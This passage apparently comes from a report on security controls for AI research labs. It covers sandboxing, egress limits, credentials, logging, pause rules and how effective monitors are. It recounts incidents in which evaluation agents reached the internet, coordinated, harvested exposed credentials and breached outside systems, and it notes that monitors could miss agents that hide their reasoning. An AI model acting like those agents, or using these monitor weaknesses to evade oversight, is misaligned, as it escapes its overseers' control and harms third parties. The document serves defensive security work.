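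Anthropic had earlier planned something similar but less disruptive. In a non-binding list from October 2024, it said it would give researchers easy-to-use tools without direct access to the weights. Anyone who did need access would get it temporarily, with as few permissions as possible, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Thiergart and colleagues would also require two people to authorise operations on protected weights, one of them with the highest of five clearance levels. Each higher level involves more thorough vetting and monitoring.

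RAND's controls for deployed models are more basic. They include limiting access by role, encrypting weights in storage and in transit, and keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices. Most laboratories could adopt these controls quickly. But the model process normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, so encrypted storage won't protect them from an agent that can run code inside that process.

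### Running code and reaching the network

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from its models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It enforces network limits separately at the sandbox and across the surrounding cluster. Outgoing connections can reach only approved destinations, and further controls are meant to stop an agent or a compromised service from changing its own limits.

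The second layer protects against a failure of the first, but it wouldn't have stopped the July attack if it had also allowed connections to the package server. OpenAI also decided to isolate, restrict or replace supporting services, which addresses that problem more directly. The company plans to have its own models regularly test whether the restrictions still work, because people often open gaps by accident when they change a system, and a diagram of the original design won't show them.

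OpenAI still lets high-risk workloads use a cached internet service for specific tasks. In May, agents used an earlier version of this service to create files and programs on Hugging Face. A laboratory with a similar service should make it refuse requests that change anything on another site. Even a request to read a page can carry information in its address, so the safest option is to store the needed pages in advance and turn off live access.

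Anthropic also strengthened its sandboxes after problems with agents. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of its models, then announced on 31 August that it had resumed them with real-time monitoring and stricter requirements for third parties.

Specialists disagree about whether to go further and disconnect the research network. Thiergart and colleagues' design depends on disconnection, but Anthropic wrote in May that early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. Anthropic still planned to finish the first phase of a project that includes building a mock secure research environment. The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, so the two timetables are compatible, but a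 laboratory may need protection before then.

Data entering an isolated network can also be dangerous. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it for attacks on AI systems, with people reviewing at least a sample of what the software flags. They admit that even the best detectors can't reliably catch sophisticated attacks. Interpretability datasets would probably trigger false alarms in this screening, as with injection filters.

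### Credentials and logs

During the first repairs in July, OpenAI removed the package-server credential that many agents had shared. It now plans to monitor changes to identities and permissions across its research systems. Sensors on individual machines will look for programs that gain extra rights, and tripwires will raise an alert when an agent accesses something it has no reason to use.

Anthropic's 2024 list includes planting fake model weights and watching for anyone who opens them. This can work well because no experiment needs the fake weights. An agent might open them by mistake while looking for a checkpoint, so an alert doesn't prove theft, but the laboratory would learn that the agent was searching outside its task.

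More broadly, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027. It calls this goal "eyes on everything" and plans to use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. Its policy also recommends that once AI does much of the research behind safety decisions, analysts should seriously consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. This standard is demanding because agents would produce the experimental results, search the logs and perhaps help write the safety case. If the same model did all three jobs, one fault could affect the whole process.

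### Stopping an experiment

OpenAI has published the clearest rule for emergencies. It monitors models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule could have made a large difference on 19 July, when responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after an alert. A pause at 30 minutes would have come about two hours before agents read secrets from OpenAI's cloud store. Responders would still have had to identify the right runs quickly. When OpenAI published its plan in August, it was still developing the tools to stop every run of a particular type and working on stopping evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page.

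Laboratories need other protections even if they respond quickly. If notification and investigation each took the full 30 minutes, an agent would have an hour. That is enough time to copy a large model over a fast connection unless the laboratory also limits how much data can leave.

NIST warns that requiring two people to approve an action can be dangerous when safety depends on an immediate response. A sensible arrangement would let any one responder stop an experiment but require two people to restart it. OpenAI plans to clarify who can stop and restart experiments, but has not published the final rules. Ending an agent's session may leave its programs running or an edited model in memory, so an interpretability laboratory's stop procedure should cover those too.

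### Would OpenAI's monitors have caught the attack in time?

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, and the timeline makes that plausible. The agents first reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's systems first revealed credentials to them, and set up their message board about 60 hours before that disclosure. They found the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials only 19 hours before it, so a page more than a day ahead would have had to come from earlier behaviour. If OpenAI counts the breach from the first command the agents ran on Hugging Face's machines, about 11 hours after the disclosure, the credentials could have triggered the page.

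OpenAI also found its monitors very effective when it tested them on activity from the incident. A separate tool, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. These results are good evidence that the attack was detectable.

The results of the retrospective review are weaker evidence about how well the monitors will work next time, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at finding this type of behaviour. A monitor improved with knowledge of one attack should do well on that attack. A fairer test would use later incidents that played no part in the improvements.

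The result also doesn't measure how many false alarms the system would produce. If it wrongly raised a severe alert in one run out of 1,000, an evaluation with 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alerts, and spending 30 minutes on each would take ten hours of staff time. Sorting real alerts from false ones would be especially hard in ExploitGym, because agents are supposed to hack the assigned target but not the package server. A useful test should therefore include ordinary runs and report false alarms as well as detected attacks.

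A test on saved transcripts also cannot show that the monitor would be running. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations involved in the attack. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the stronger Astra models, it requires monitoring for every use with tools.

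An alert helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff let the run continue after an accurate one. The pause rule should help, but a tired responder could still dismiss the next alert as false. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that always require escalation, including attempts to cross a security boundary, which would leave less to the responder's judgement.

OpenAI's statement is therefore credible as a claim about detection, but it doesn't show that the company would have prevented the breach. The agents in July also made little effort to hide from people. A model that concealed its plans or wrote down less of its reasoning would be harder for the same monitor to catch.

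### What a small group can do

A university group can meet more of this guidance than might be expected from its budget, particularly if it studies public models. Such a group has no secret weights to protect, so it can concentrate on securing its results, credentials and the other systems on its network.

| Part of the system | Within reach of a small group | Likely to need a large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
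| Reading activations | Tools that give no direct access to the weights (Anthropic) | An isolated enclave that runs only signed code (Thiergart and colleagues) |
| Editing weights | Permissions based on each person's role (RAND) | Two-person approval with the highest level of staff vetting (Thiergart and colleagues) |
| Running code | A virtual machine for untrusted code (OpenAI) | AI chips that refuse unsigned code (Thiergart and colleagues) |
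| Credentials | No credential shared between runs (OpenAI) | Temporary access managed across a whole company (Anthropic) |
| Logs | Logs that reveal later changes (Thiergart and colleagues) | Central records of all critical development, searched by AI (Anthropic) |
| Egress | A short list of approved destinations (OpenAI) | A hardware limit on data leaving a disconnected network (Thiergart and colleagues) |
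| Emergency shutdown | A rule to pause unless staff can show an alert is false (OpenAI) | Staff on call at all hours and company-wide shutdown tools (OpenAI) |

The requirements in the middle column mostly take time and discipline. A researcher can install the software in advance, start the agent in a virtual machine that contains no personal credentials, and send the logs to another computer. University network staff can often help block outside connections. These steps would have made the May incidents at OpenAI less likely.

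Staffing is harder to scale down, because keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time jobs. A group of three could instead run agents only while somebody is available to respond, or have a program outside the sandbox stop the run after a set time or a forbidden connection attempt. This would interrupt some harmless experiments, but restarting an agent usually takes much less work than investigating what it did overnight.

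Small groups can't realistically meet the strictest requirements for private weights. Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded rooms, specialised chips and two people present whenever anyone is in the secure area. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts even leading companies at about RAND's level 3, far short of these requirements. An academic group that needs to study a private model would do better to use the owner's research interface or a clean room than to accept a copy of the weights that it can't protect.
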